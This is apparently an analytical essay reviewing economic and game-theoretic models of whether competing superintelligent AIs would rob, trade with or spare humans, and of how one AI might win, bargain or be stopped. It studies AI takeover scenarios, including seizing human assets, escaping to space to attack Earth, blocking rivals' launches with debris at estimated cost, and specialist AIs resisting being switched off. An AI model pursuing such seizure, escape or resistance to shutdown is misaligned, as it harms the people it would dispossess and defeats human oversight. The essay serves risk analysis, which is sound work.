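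The patience condition is still δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s), but T is now what the AI skims and s is what it can still take each period after some of the humans have left. The more the departing humans can take with them, the smaller s is and the less patient the AI has to be to hold back. In the earlier example with S = 10, T = 2.1 and s = 2, reducing s to zero would lower the threshold from 0.9875 to 0.79. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would then hold back until the danger reached about 20 percent per period, instead of 0.25 percent.

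But s falls only if the AI loses its later income when the people leave. Miners can take their skills and some of their machines, but the land, the ore and the sunlight stay behind. If the AI planned to earn its 2 per period by putting its own robots on the land, it would lose nothing when the humans left.

Thompson also treats T as fixed, although AIs would lower T if they competed for people by taking less from them. The table keeps S = 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, and assumes that an AI earns nothing from humans after robbing them.

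| Amount skimmed per period (T) | Patience threshold | Largest danger per period at which skimming still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1% |

As competition among the AIs increases, humans keep more of what they produce, but each AI earns less from them and so has less to lose by robbing them. People might be safer among two or three AIs that still earn a decent income from them than among a dozen whose competition has reduced that income to almost nothing.

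Humans must also have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less than the local AI, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If every AI seized everything it could reach, people would gain nothing by moving, so the threat to leave would not restrain any of them.

### Humans with nowhere to go

Humans may be trapped because they cannot move, because the AIs collude, or because one AI is far stronger than the rest. Such a monopolist still wants people to keep producing, as Olson's kings did. Thompson adds that the monopolist might limit its own power, for example by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, because people who trust the limit will invest more.

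Thompson acknowledges that the same model covers slavery. An AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education as long as these raised the people's output by more than they cost. In his terms, the humans would have avoided the worst outcome, but few people would call this protection.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from humans and no stake in what they produce afterwards. He adapts an idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In Thompson's version, the humans produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants zinc has to pay the humans before they produce it.

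Let E be the value of the trade to the AI, I the value of ignoring the humans and doing something else, and β the AI's discount factor between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E

If the trade is worth 6 and ignoring the humans is worth 5, β must be at least 0.83 for the AI to trade. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone, and they live at subsistence level.

This argument assumes that the AI would rather ignore people living at subsistence level than rob them. That is plausible if the zinc is still in the ground and only humans can mine it. But an AI with its own robots can take the mine, and it then loses nothing if the humans refuse to work.

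### Secure and insecure control

Thompson gives one example in which competition among several AIs protects people, and another in which many superhuman AIs each have a "tenuous claim" to what humans own and only one chance to take it. The examples differ in how secure each AI's control is. An AI that no rival can dislodge can expect to skim from the same people next year unless it drives them away by treating them badly, so it has a reason to leave them something. An AI that may lose its territory however well it behaves has much less reason to do so.

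Thompson takes the AI's patience as given and concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future. If each failure had an independent 20 percent chance, all three would occur together less than 1 percent of the time. But a war between AIs could cause all three by destroying human governments, closing the borders, and making each AI too unsure of its survival to care much about the future. If such a war had a 20 percent chance, the worst outcome could be almost that likely.

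Thompson also warns against designing AIs to care only about the short term. Some researchers have proposed this because such an AI should have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson argues that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would be more inclined to take everything at once. An insecure rivalry could have the same effect on an AI designed to be patient.

When control is insecure, humans' freedom to leave can put them in more danger. Suppose two AIs each have an industrial base of 1, and the people living under one of them own separate assets worth 1. If they take those assets to the other AI, its base will be twice as large as that of the AI they left. The AI they are leaving would do better to destroy the assets or stop the people from going. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after millions of its citizens had left for the West.

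Payment in advance also depends on secure control of territory, because an AI that may lose its territory before the zinc arrives is making a risky loan. With β at 0.99 and the threshold at 0.83, it would stop lending once the chance of that loss exceeded about 16 percent.

So Thompson's market for theft works only if AIs compete for people but cannot easily conquer each other. This could happen if defence took far fewer resources than attack. Nobody knows whether it would between superintelligences, but his model assumes that it would.

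### Rivals who notice broken promises

An AI that breaks a promise to humans might lose the chance to make deals with other AIs, because they could see what it had done and wonder whether it would cheat them too. An AI with no rivals doesn't face this risk.

Let g be what the AI gains by breaking its promise, V the value of its future deals with other AIs, and r the fraction of that value it would lose by cheating humans. It should keep the promise if

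r × V > g

This can hold even if the other AIs care very little. Once AIs have industries far larger than anything humans own, robbing humans might gain an AI only a billionth of what it expects to gain from deals with its peers. It should then keep its word to humans if breaking it would reduce its gains from those deals by more than a billionth.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives a reason to think r could be zero. The MIRI researchers compare an AI to a used-car salesman who knows which buyers can tell a working car from a broken one. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman asks $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay only if more than 80 percent of such cars work. But the salesman can sell the good cars to mechanics and the broken ones to everyone else, so a mechanic who knows this can still safely buy from him.

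MIRI also designed a program, PrudentBot, that behaves in roughly this way. It cooperates with programs that it can prove will cooperate with it, but it exploits some that would cooperate whatever it did. If superintelligences can examine each other's reasoning this closely, they will not need to judge a potential partner by how it has treated humans.

The essay's example of the broken treaties with Native Americans is weaker. The MIRI researchers infer that the damage to the Europeans' reputations was not enough to stop them, but the Europeans gained a great deal of land by breaking the treaties. Their behaviour shows that g was larger than r × V, which is weak evidence about an AI that would gain almost nothing by breaking its word.

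The protection humans get from having other AIs watch how they are treated therefore depends on how well AIs can inspect each other's reasoning. If they can't, they will pay more attention to each other's records with humans, which are useful evidence of character. But they will also find it harder to trust each other, so they will be more likely to race for resources and will have stronger reasons to take what humans have.

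Rivalry could also help humans choose which AIs to trust. An AI might be able to tell which of its competitors would keep their word, even if humans could not, and might gain customers by exposing a liar. But the accuser could also be lying, or could be colluding with the accused to deceive humans. Rivalry would help most if several AIs had opposed interests and the evidence was simple enough for humans to check.

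### Humans as allies

Humans could also offer their support to one side. Suppose two equal AIs each have an industrial base of K and will divide the solar system in proportion to their strength. Humans own assets worth H, which they can lend to either. The AI with human support ends up with (K + H)/(2K + H) of the solar system, and the other gets K/(2K + H). The difference is

H/(2K + H)

This is the most that either AI should give humans for the alliance, and if the AIs bid against each other, their offers should rise close to it. If humans own as much as each AI does, they could ask for a third of the solar system. After the AIs' holdings have doubled ten times and humans own about a thousandth as much as each AI, humans could still ask for 0.05 percent. That is about a million times Earth's share of the Sun's light.

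But the same assets would also be worth seizing. An AI would prefer to pay for them if they were useless without willing humans, or if their owners could destroy them before it arrived. Both conditions are more likely while factories still need human workers and governments control weapons than after ten doublings.

Humans would also have to trust their ally to reward them after it wins, when no rival is left to compete for their support. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives an example from the eighteenth century, when the East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become the province's ruler. Soon afterwards, the Company effectively ruled Bengal itself. The essay adds that other rulers rewarded their foreign supporters generously, and it attributes this to differences in how people experience honour.

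Humans could demand payment in advance, as in Thompson's one-shot case, perhaps in technology or computing hardware. But they could keep it only if the winner could not or would not take it back. They would also become a target during the conflict, since the other AI could restore the balance by destroying them. Neutral humans would not face that danger, although either AI might still want their property.

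### Trade under enforceable contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

The argument assumes only that the goals of the AIs in this game do not perfectly overlap with ours, Salib said in the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025). The company that owns such an AI would still prefer to replace it with one whose goals were closer to the company's, so the AI would have a reason to resist.

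Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead of a contract not to attack, which no court would be left to enforce after a successful attack. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could step in if either side cheated. If each round of trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 rounds are worth more than the 5,000 gained by attacking.

This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of rounds required. But if an AI is too impatient, no number of rounds would make trade worth more than attacking. With a discount factor of δ per round, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, it is worth 300. The risk of losing its position to a rival has the same effect as impatience. Even an AI that did not mind waiting would attack if that risk were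 above 0.06 percent per round.

If a round lasts a day, that is roughly a 20 percent chance per year. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little. The amount the AI earns from trade in a year, compared with what it could seize, matters more. If a year's trade were worth a tenth of the prize, an AI that did not discount the future would keep trading at any annual danger below about 10 percent. But the model also assumes that the prize does not grow. An AI in a race could use seized factories to build more factories, and trade would then have to bring in much more to be the better choice.

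Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups in recent times. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. One review found that about twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite.

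Those people could not easily replace their trading partners, though, and even they sometimes fought. The European powers traded heavily with each other before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among the conflicts that fear of a rising rival may have caused. They believe trade would make such wars less likely because both sides gain from it, but the sums above show that the effect depends on how much each side expects to gain before its position changes.

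### Whether human work would be worth its keep

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer. AIs could buy land or metal from people for a while, but once they had bought everything they valued more than its owners did, people would have only their labour left to trade. Like Thompson, they appeal to comparative advantage, and they argue that human labour could stay valuable for longer than many people expect.

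This holds while AI labour is scarce, but an AI that can always build another robot may have a better use for the land that supports a human. Farming uses about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that land could supply around 50 kilowatts on average, enough to run a few dozen of today's most powerful AI chips. An AI that owned the land would gain by leaving it to a farmer only if the farmer's work was worth more than the chips' work.

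People could become cheaper to support, since factories that made food with electricity might need only a kilowatt or two for each person. Humans might also do work that customers valued because a human did it. But an AI in a race would fall behind if it employed people at a loss while its rival replaced them with machines. Competition would probably raise wages while people were useful, then speed up their replacement.

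People who owned land could live on the rent even if nobody wanted to hire them. Their safety would then depend on whether the AIs respected their ownership.

### One law for humans and AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees do not expect to have many skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thinks robots could be good neighbours of this kind whatever their values, even if they had little need for human labour, as long as they used the same law among themselves as with us.

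*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* argues that such robots would have no more reason to exterminate humans than we have to exterminate everyone over 100. It assumes they would gain power gradually and peacefully, obeying the shared law at every step.

Rival AIs need rules about who owns which asteroid, if only to avoid fighting over each one, and humans could benefit from the same rules. This argument depends on rivalry, because an AI that owned everything would have nobody to dispute its property and so no need for a law to protect it.

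Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would not need human instincts to respect property. He describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. He points out that many hunter-gatherers instead expected skilled hunters to give up their catch, and ridiculed, expelled or sometimes murdered those who were not generous enough.

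This supports the claim that property rights come from coordination rather than human nature. But it also shows that a group can coordinate to take things from some of its members. AIs could respect each other's property but not ours, just as American settlers respected each other's property but took land from Native tribes.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, starts from an objection to Hanson. A powerful AI would take someone's property if the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner might have produced with it. A shared law can raise that cost because others who rely on the law may punish the thief, but only if they see the theft as a threat to themselves.

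Weaker AIs might protect humans. If the strongest AIs may rob anyone who cannot resist, an AI that expects newer systems to overtake it has reason to worry that it will be next. Davidson considered the same fear of setting a precedent for alliances between countries. The fear would be weaker if the AIs allowed only humans to be robbed, since the distinction between humans and machines is easy to recognize and no AI would count as human.

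Humans could help protect their wealth by mixing it with the AIs'. If people owed money to AIs, or owned shares in the same companies, an AI that robbed them would also hurt other AIs. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover the money they had lent to the victims, and they became reluctant to do business with anyone in Portugal.

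The Inquisition carried on anyway. It kept the confiscated property, while the country's other merchants bore much of the cost, and the king and the nobility could do little to stop it. An AI racing a rival might face a similar choice. If it robbed humans, it would keep all of the lead it gained but share the damage to the law with everyone else. The other AIs could deter it only if they acted together while they were still strong enough to punish it.

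## Rivalry ended by one system's victory

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to fear punishment by its rivals or race them. It could establish what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control taxes and territory. An AI that defeated all its rivals would be a singleton, but a democratic world republic could also be one.

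### The case for one winner and the case for several

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that with a lead of a few months, the first superintelligence might improve itself and its technology enough to stop every other project from catching up. *The polarity problem* compares how long the first power-seeking AI takes to gain power with how long it is before the next one appears. If the first period is much shorter than the second, later AIs will probably be too weak to defend themselves.

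In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo describes and then disputes the argument that a single project is unlikely to gain such an advantage. According to that argument, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Progress might instead resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many groups growing together as they trade and steal each other's technology. Any leader would then face competitors that were only slightly weaker and could unite against it.

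The last step is doubtful. The second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful one if they fought together, but they rarely try. AI projects might form alliances and still end up as two or three blocs of similar strength, each afraid of the others.

A leader also needs a larger advantage if defence is easier than attack. Suppose a defender can hold out against an attacker up to three times its size. A leader whose industry doubles every month then needs a lead of about seven weeks. If the defender can hold out against an attacker a thousand times its size, the leader needs ten months. A follower that sees the gap widening may attack before then, so a leader cannot always wait until it is sure to win.

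In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi lists three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, formed by agreement or conquest; strong coordination among many actors; and a strong defensive advantage. If defence were strong enough, no single AI would win, but each could ignore what the others were doing and would not need to hurry.

### How far ahead today's leaders are

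The best recent evidence on how long one AI model stays ahead of the others comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

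Some of these changes were probably between models from the same developer. The website Globaia, which uses the same index, counts only 12 times that the record has passed between companies since GPT-4. In November 2026, the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* adds that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees when tested on real work. The systems competing for the lead are still well short of superintelligence.

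Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; it had earlier estimated three. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

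The table shows how much larger the leader would be if its industry were ahead by the same amount of time.

| Lead | Size ratio if industry doubles yearly | Size ratio if industry doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 128 |
| 10 months | 1.8 | about 1,000 |

At yearly doubling, none of these leads would give anyone a decisive advantage through size alone. At monthly doubling, even the four-month lag might.

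Rivals with similar models may be far apart in industry. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, but copying a factory takes months or years. The developer of the best model may own few factories, and a government with a slightly worse model may control many. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Horinger's capacity doubled every year, it would take nearly four years to reach the present size of Colossus 2. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it shows how a developer only a few months behind in software could be years behind in hardware.

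A four-month lead in AI would matter in war only once the leader had used it to build better weapons or defences, which would require factories. The company with the best model has no army, and several governments have nuclear missiles regardless of which models they use.

The lead could matter more once AI did most of the research. If AI made research a hundred times faster, the leader would make 33 years of progress, at today's pace, in four months. A military from 1958 would have had little chance against one from 1991, apart from its nuclear weapons. But the followers' research would also speed up, so the lag might shrink.

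### How likely a single winner is

Few people have published a probability that one system will win. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that he thought the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not", but that hypothesis says only that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton by some route. A world government that countries agreed to would count, as would a world in which everybody had come to share the same values. Somebody could put the chance of a singleton at 60 percent, expect two thirds of that to come from agreement or shared values, and so give one side's victory only 20 percent.

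Bostrom's main evidence for a singleton is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. He adds that better surveillance and lie detection could help one form, while cryptography could make it harder. The trend is weak evidence for victory by one AI, because some of these larger groups formed by agreement and others by conquest.

Assadi shows how to combine one's own estimates, without arguing for any particular probability. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a world government, a 50 percent chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50 percent chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that none of the three occurs is then 12.5 percent. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could stop the competition, so it would continue with at least roughly that probability.

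Davidson's bet against a company outgrowing the world covers only one route to victory and excludes violence. None of these judgments gives a usable probability that one AI will defeat the rest.

### Shutting rivals out of space

By Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach of Earth. An AI that had won on Earth would still have to control the rest of the solar system or stop others from getting there.

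Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, asks whether somebody could block the way by filling low orbits with debris. A rocket leaving Earth passes through the most crowded region in about eight minutes. The expected number of destructive collisions on the way is

E = nσvT

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the area the rocket presents to them, v their speed relative to the rocket, and T the time it spends among them. The rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−E). Moorhouse estimates that E is now about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in two million launches.

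Accidental debris would probably not block access to space. Collisions between satellites create fragments that can hit other satellites, which could start a chain reaction. But even in a pessimistic version of this chain reaction, Moorhouse gets an E of only 0.25, at which 78 percent of rockets would survive.

An actor could do more damage by deliberately releasing particles about a millimetre across. At an E of 10, other actors would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one got through, and at an E of 100, no realistic number would be enough.

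Moorhouse says this would take roughly 6,000 tons of debris for an E of 10 and 60,000 for an E of 100, but he seems to have converted the units incorrectly. By his formula, each kilogram adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ expected collisions, so the figures should be about 59,000 and 590,000 tonnes. At his launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, even the smaller amount would cost $59 billion today. He expects prices to fall to about 2 percent of today's level in 15 years, which would cut that to little more than $1 billion. The cost alone would therefore not stop a large state or an AI with its own rockets.

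Shielding is better protection. A thin outer sheet breaks a fast fragment into a cloud of smaller pieces, which spread out before they hit the wall behind it. Moorhouse estimates that, with such a sheet in front, an aluminium wall two thirds of a centimetre thick could stop a fragment about a centimetre across. A rocket the size of a Falcon 9 would need about 10 tonnes of metal for this, some of which is already in the walls of its fuel tanks. If shielding stopped 99 percent of the fragments that would otherwise destroy the rocket, an E of 100 would fall to 1, and more than a third of launches would succeed. The attacker would need a hundred times as much debris to undo this.

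The attacker would also have to set up a self-sufficient industry in space before blocking launches from Earth with debris. Until then, its rivals on Earth could see its launches and bomb the launch sites or send up their own machines. If the attacker could defeat them all on Earth, it would hardly need the debris. Launching debris from a base on the Moon would be safer for the attacker, but most loose Moon dust would not settle into low orbits around Earth. Spacecraft could carry it there, but they would need either a lot of fuel or several months of repeated braking in the upper atmosphere.

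Moorhouse thinks shielded rockets would more likely than not win in the end. When he discussed a shorter version, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, on LessWrong, he said debris now seemed much less important to him than before he studied it, but that there could be much better ways to block launches. His research note does not examine sabotage of launch sites, missiles fired at rising rockets, or weapons in orbit. An AI that already had a large industry in space might find it fairly easy to block launches with orbital weapons.

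Using orbital debris to shut rivals out of space could harm humans even if the excluded AIs survived. Those AIs could grow only on Earth, where they would compete for the land and metal that people use. The debris would also destroy satellites that governments rely on to verify arms agreements and detect missile launches, which could make a first strike more tempting.

### Attacking Earth from space

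An AI could also win by leaving Earth and attacking it from space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which friendly AIs work for companies, police forces or governments and stay on Earth because their owners have no mandate or wish to expand. A hostile AI escapes into space and uses the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or to steer an asteroid towards Earth. The defenders cannot stop the attack or recover from it.

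The post concludes that defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon somebody could build from what they leave unclaimed. A reader replied that large structures in space are fragile, and that the defenders could fire a projectile at the laser with far fewer resources than it took to build. In the reader's view, Earth should therefore have the advantage until the AI in space was much larger. The author tended to agree but thought that an AI further out could still win.

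Distance would help the attacker. A projectile moving at 20 kilometres per second needs about three months to cover the distance from Earth to the Sun. An industry that doubled every month would grow eightfold in that time, while its laser beam could cross the same distance and hit Earth in eight minutes. The attacker could also use thousands of small lasers instead of a single large one. The defenders' best chance would be to act very early, but they would have to notice the AI first.

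If this is right, even an AI that wanted only to protect people would have to expand into space sooner than it would without rivals. Expanding sooner need not harm humans, since the AI would be claiming asteroids rather than farms. The danger to humans would be greater if the AI used their land and power stations to launch its first machines a few months earlier.

### How victory changes the pressure to hurry

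One system's victory should end the rush caused by fear of losing, but the pressure to rush may peak just before the outcome is decided.

The risk of defeat is only part of the reason. Take again the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that earns 6 units per period by restraint, or 10 at once and 2 per period afterwards by seizure. Suppose it faces one decisive battle, in the next period, with even odds and no danger afterwards. Restraint is worth 6 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 600 = 303, and seizure is worth 10 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 200 = 109. A patient AI would still hold back, because it has an even chance of surviving to collect all the later income.

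That changes if what it seizes could help it win. Suppose the winner also gets the solar system, worth 100,000 units. A seizure that raised the AI's odds by 0.2 percentage points would add about 198 units to its expected gains, more than the 194 it would lose by giving up restraint. Before the battle, the AI would judge everything humans owned by how much it could improve the AI's odds of winning.

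The danger to humans therefore depends on when the decisive battle comes, because human assets do less to improve an AI's chances of winning once its own industry has outgrown them. People could still die in the fighting, even in a late battle.

An AI would give up far less by sparing humans after it has won than while it is still competing. During the rivalry, if leaving humans alone lowered its chance of winning by one percentage point, its expected loss would be one percent of the solar system. After winning, it would give up about half a billionth of the Sun's output by letting Earth keep its sunlight, which is some 20 million times less.

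The winner would have to be sure that its victory was final, because a defeated rival might have hidden a copy of itself among the asteroids, or humans might build another superintelligence. If it had little reason to spare people, it might take control of every computer and factory on Earth to remove even a very small threat. Bostrom thinks a singleton could eventually become permanently stable if its surveillance and other security technologies were good enough. A winner that secure would no longer have this reason to take control.

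The contest could also favor an AI that is willing to take human assets, because it would grow larger than an otherwise equal AI that was not, and so would be more likely to win. Assadi argues more generally that competition may change what the competitors value before anybody can stop it, so that whoever finally chooses the future has values that competition has already shaped. Even when the winner no longer has any reason to hurry, it may still care little about humans.

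### Promises when no rival is left

Rivals may also have given the AI a reason to keep its promises to humans, because it could have lost future deals with other AIs if it cheated. After victory it has no such deals to lose, so any gain from breaking a promise would be reason enough to break it.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another check that victory would remove. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As the AI uses up more of the environment, other agents gain more from stopping it, while each extra paperclip is worth less to it. A market that charges each agent for the harm it does to the others would eventually stop production. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the agents are roughly equal in power and have to take each other's welfare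 into account. An AI that had defeated its rivals could refuse to pay the charge.

Bostrom lists the protections that people lose when a single power, which he calls a singleton, rules everywhere. If one country is badly governed today, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants, or show its people a better way to live. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. A good singleton might preserve different societies inside itself to reduce the danger, but it would decide whether to do so.

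No outside party could enforce the winner's promises to the humans who helped it win. If humans held a weapon that could really punish the winner, it would not yet be a singleton. Its human helpers would therefore depend on its willingness to keep its word.

### Whether the winner's own agents would compete

The winning system would need many machines to run the solar system, and some of them might become its rivals. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) argues that this danger could prevent an AI from seizing power.

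He starts from a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Let f(s) be the resources held by a person of strength s, and c(s) the resources an AI must use to become that strong. If f(s) is greater than the rate at which c(s) rises, for every s, the AI gains more from robbing each additional victim than it uses to become strong enough to do so. It then keeps growing stronger until it has taken everything.

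Gans next assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. A paperclip maximiser that built one would face the problem that humans face with the paperclip maximiser. The specialist would have different goals, want more resources, and be stronger than its maker. It would take everything, leaving the maximiser with no paperclips. A superintelligence that foresaw this would build specialists in research, which it could control, but none in gaining power. It would have to get its resources through trade, and humans would be no worse off.

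Gans argues that programming the specialist to hand over what it takes and then switch itself off might not solve this, because the specialist could never be completely certain that it had finished. Since switching off would be irreversible, it might keep gathering power in case its maker needed more, and use resources its maker wanted for paperclips.

His argument is much weaker when there are rivals. Let q be the chance that an AI loses control of its specialist, and h the chance that a rival destroys it if it doesn't build one. If the specialist would protect it completely, the AI survives with probability 1 − q by building it and 1 − h by refusing, so it should build if q is less than h. Gans considers a single AI that faces only humans, so in effect h is 0, and his proof takes q to be 1. In a close race between AIs, h could be large, and each might accept a considerable risk of losing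 control.

In Gans's model, the AI refuses to build specialist systems, but an AI that won such a race would already have built them. With no rivals left, it would have good reason to switch them off, and they might have good reason to resist. That could start a second contest between the winner and the systems that helped it win.

Gans acknowledges that the problem disappears if an AI can improve itself without becoming or creating something with different goals. It could then send exact copies of itself to Mercury and the asteroids, and none would want to take resources from the others as long as they all wanted the same result. This should hold for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them. It might not hold for one that wants to be in charge itself, since each copy could want to be the one in charge.

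Assadi expects that advanced AIs could preserve their values through digital error correction and restore an earlier state if their goals drifted. That makes a lasting split less likely than Gans's model implies, at least within the solar system, where the winner could compare its copies within hours. If a split still happened, humans would again live among competing AIs, but they would probably own much less than they did before the first contest.

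## Rivalry ended by a bargain

A war for the solar system would destroy factories and solar collectors that the winner could have used. If the AIs agreed in advance to divide the resources according to their chances of winning, each could expect to end up with more than it would by fighting, and none would need to hurry to prepare for war.

### Why both sides should prefer a deal

States could make the same saving, yet they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from agreeing first. Suppose the winner of a war takes everything, A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize than fight. In general, if A's chance of winning is p and the costs of war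 are cA and cB, the possible deals give A between p − cA and p + cB, a range as wide as the two costs combined.

Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely and that neither likes to gamble with it. Sunlight and asteroids are easy to divide, but an AI might like to gamble. If it could reach its goal only with the whole solar system, it would prefer a 60 percent chance of everything to a guaranteed 60 percent share. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even sides like this would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, because the winner would receive a solar system that no war had damaged. But the loser would have to hand over everything without a fight.

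A deal can also fail because the sides overrate their chances of winning. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will not accept a share below 0.5 and B will not accept one below 0.6. Those shares add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe boasts, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped them to stop the plan from working.

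An AI that had found a flaw in its rival's software would be in Japan's position, because proving that it could shut down the rival's factories would show the rival what to repair. Superintelligences might still estimate each other's strength better than governments do, but this would not prevent every war, since some begin after the uncertainty has cleared up. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. He explains such wars by the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it.

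### Why a fast shift in power breaks a bargain

Suppose the solar system yields 1 unit per period and both AIs have a discount factor of 0.99, so owning it forever is worth 100. A war reduces each side's payoff by 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from next period on it would win with probability 0.9.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this period, which is the whole yield. From the next period on, fighting would be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A could keep everything and B would gain nothing by resisting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B if A bargains as hard as it can.

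B cannot rely on a more generous promise from A if it would leave A with less than 80, because once A is stronger, it can always get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting. At most 20 remains for B. With this period's yield included, the best peace B can believe in is worth 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. This is still less than 30, so B attacks.

A also loses because it cannot commit itself. The war is worth 50 to A, while a binding promise to give B 30 would have left A with 70.

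A could give B more if the shift in power took longer. In the table, A's chance of winning rises to 0.9 in equal steps. B receives the whole yield until A's chance reaches 0.9, and afterwards A keeps only the equivalent of the 80 it could get by fighting.

| Periods until A's chance of winning reaches 0.9 | Most that A can credibly offer B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 27.6 |
| 14 | 30.5 |

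B would accept only the last of these offers. Superintelligent rivals could easily be nearer the top of the table. On the accelerating growth curve used earlier, a leader with 60 percent of all industry reaches 90 percent after four doublings, which would take at most four months if industry already doubled every month. A few months of sunlight are negligible compared with the billions of years that follow, so the leader would have very little to offer. Bargains would then be hardest to make when the AIs had the most to gain from slowing down.

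Fast growth does not have this effect if both AIs grow equally fast. If each doubles every month, the ratio between them stays the same, and so should their odds of winning. A bargain is in danger when one AI is getting further ahead and the other can see it.

For very patient sides, Powell's theory gives a simple test. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the prize and that a sudden shift would lower B's chance of winning by Δ. B fights now if

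Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a drop of more than 11 percentage points is enough to make B attack. If war destroys a third, the drop must exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half, no drop is large enough. Rivals would therefore find it easier to keep a bargain if they could only fight by wrecking the solar system than if they could disable each other within hours and with little damage.

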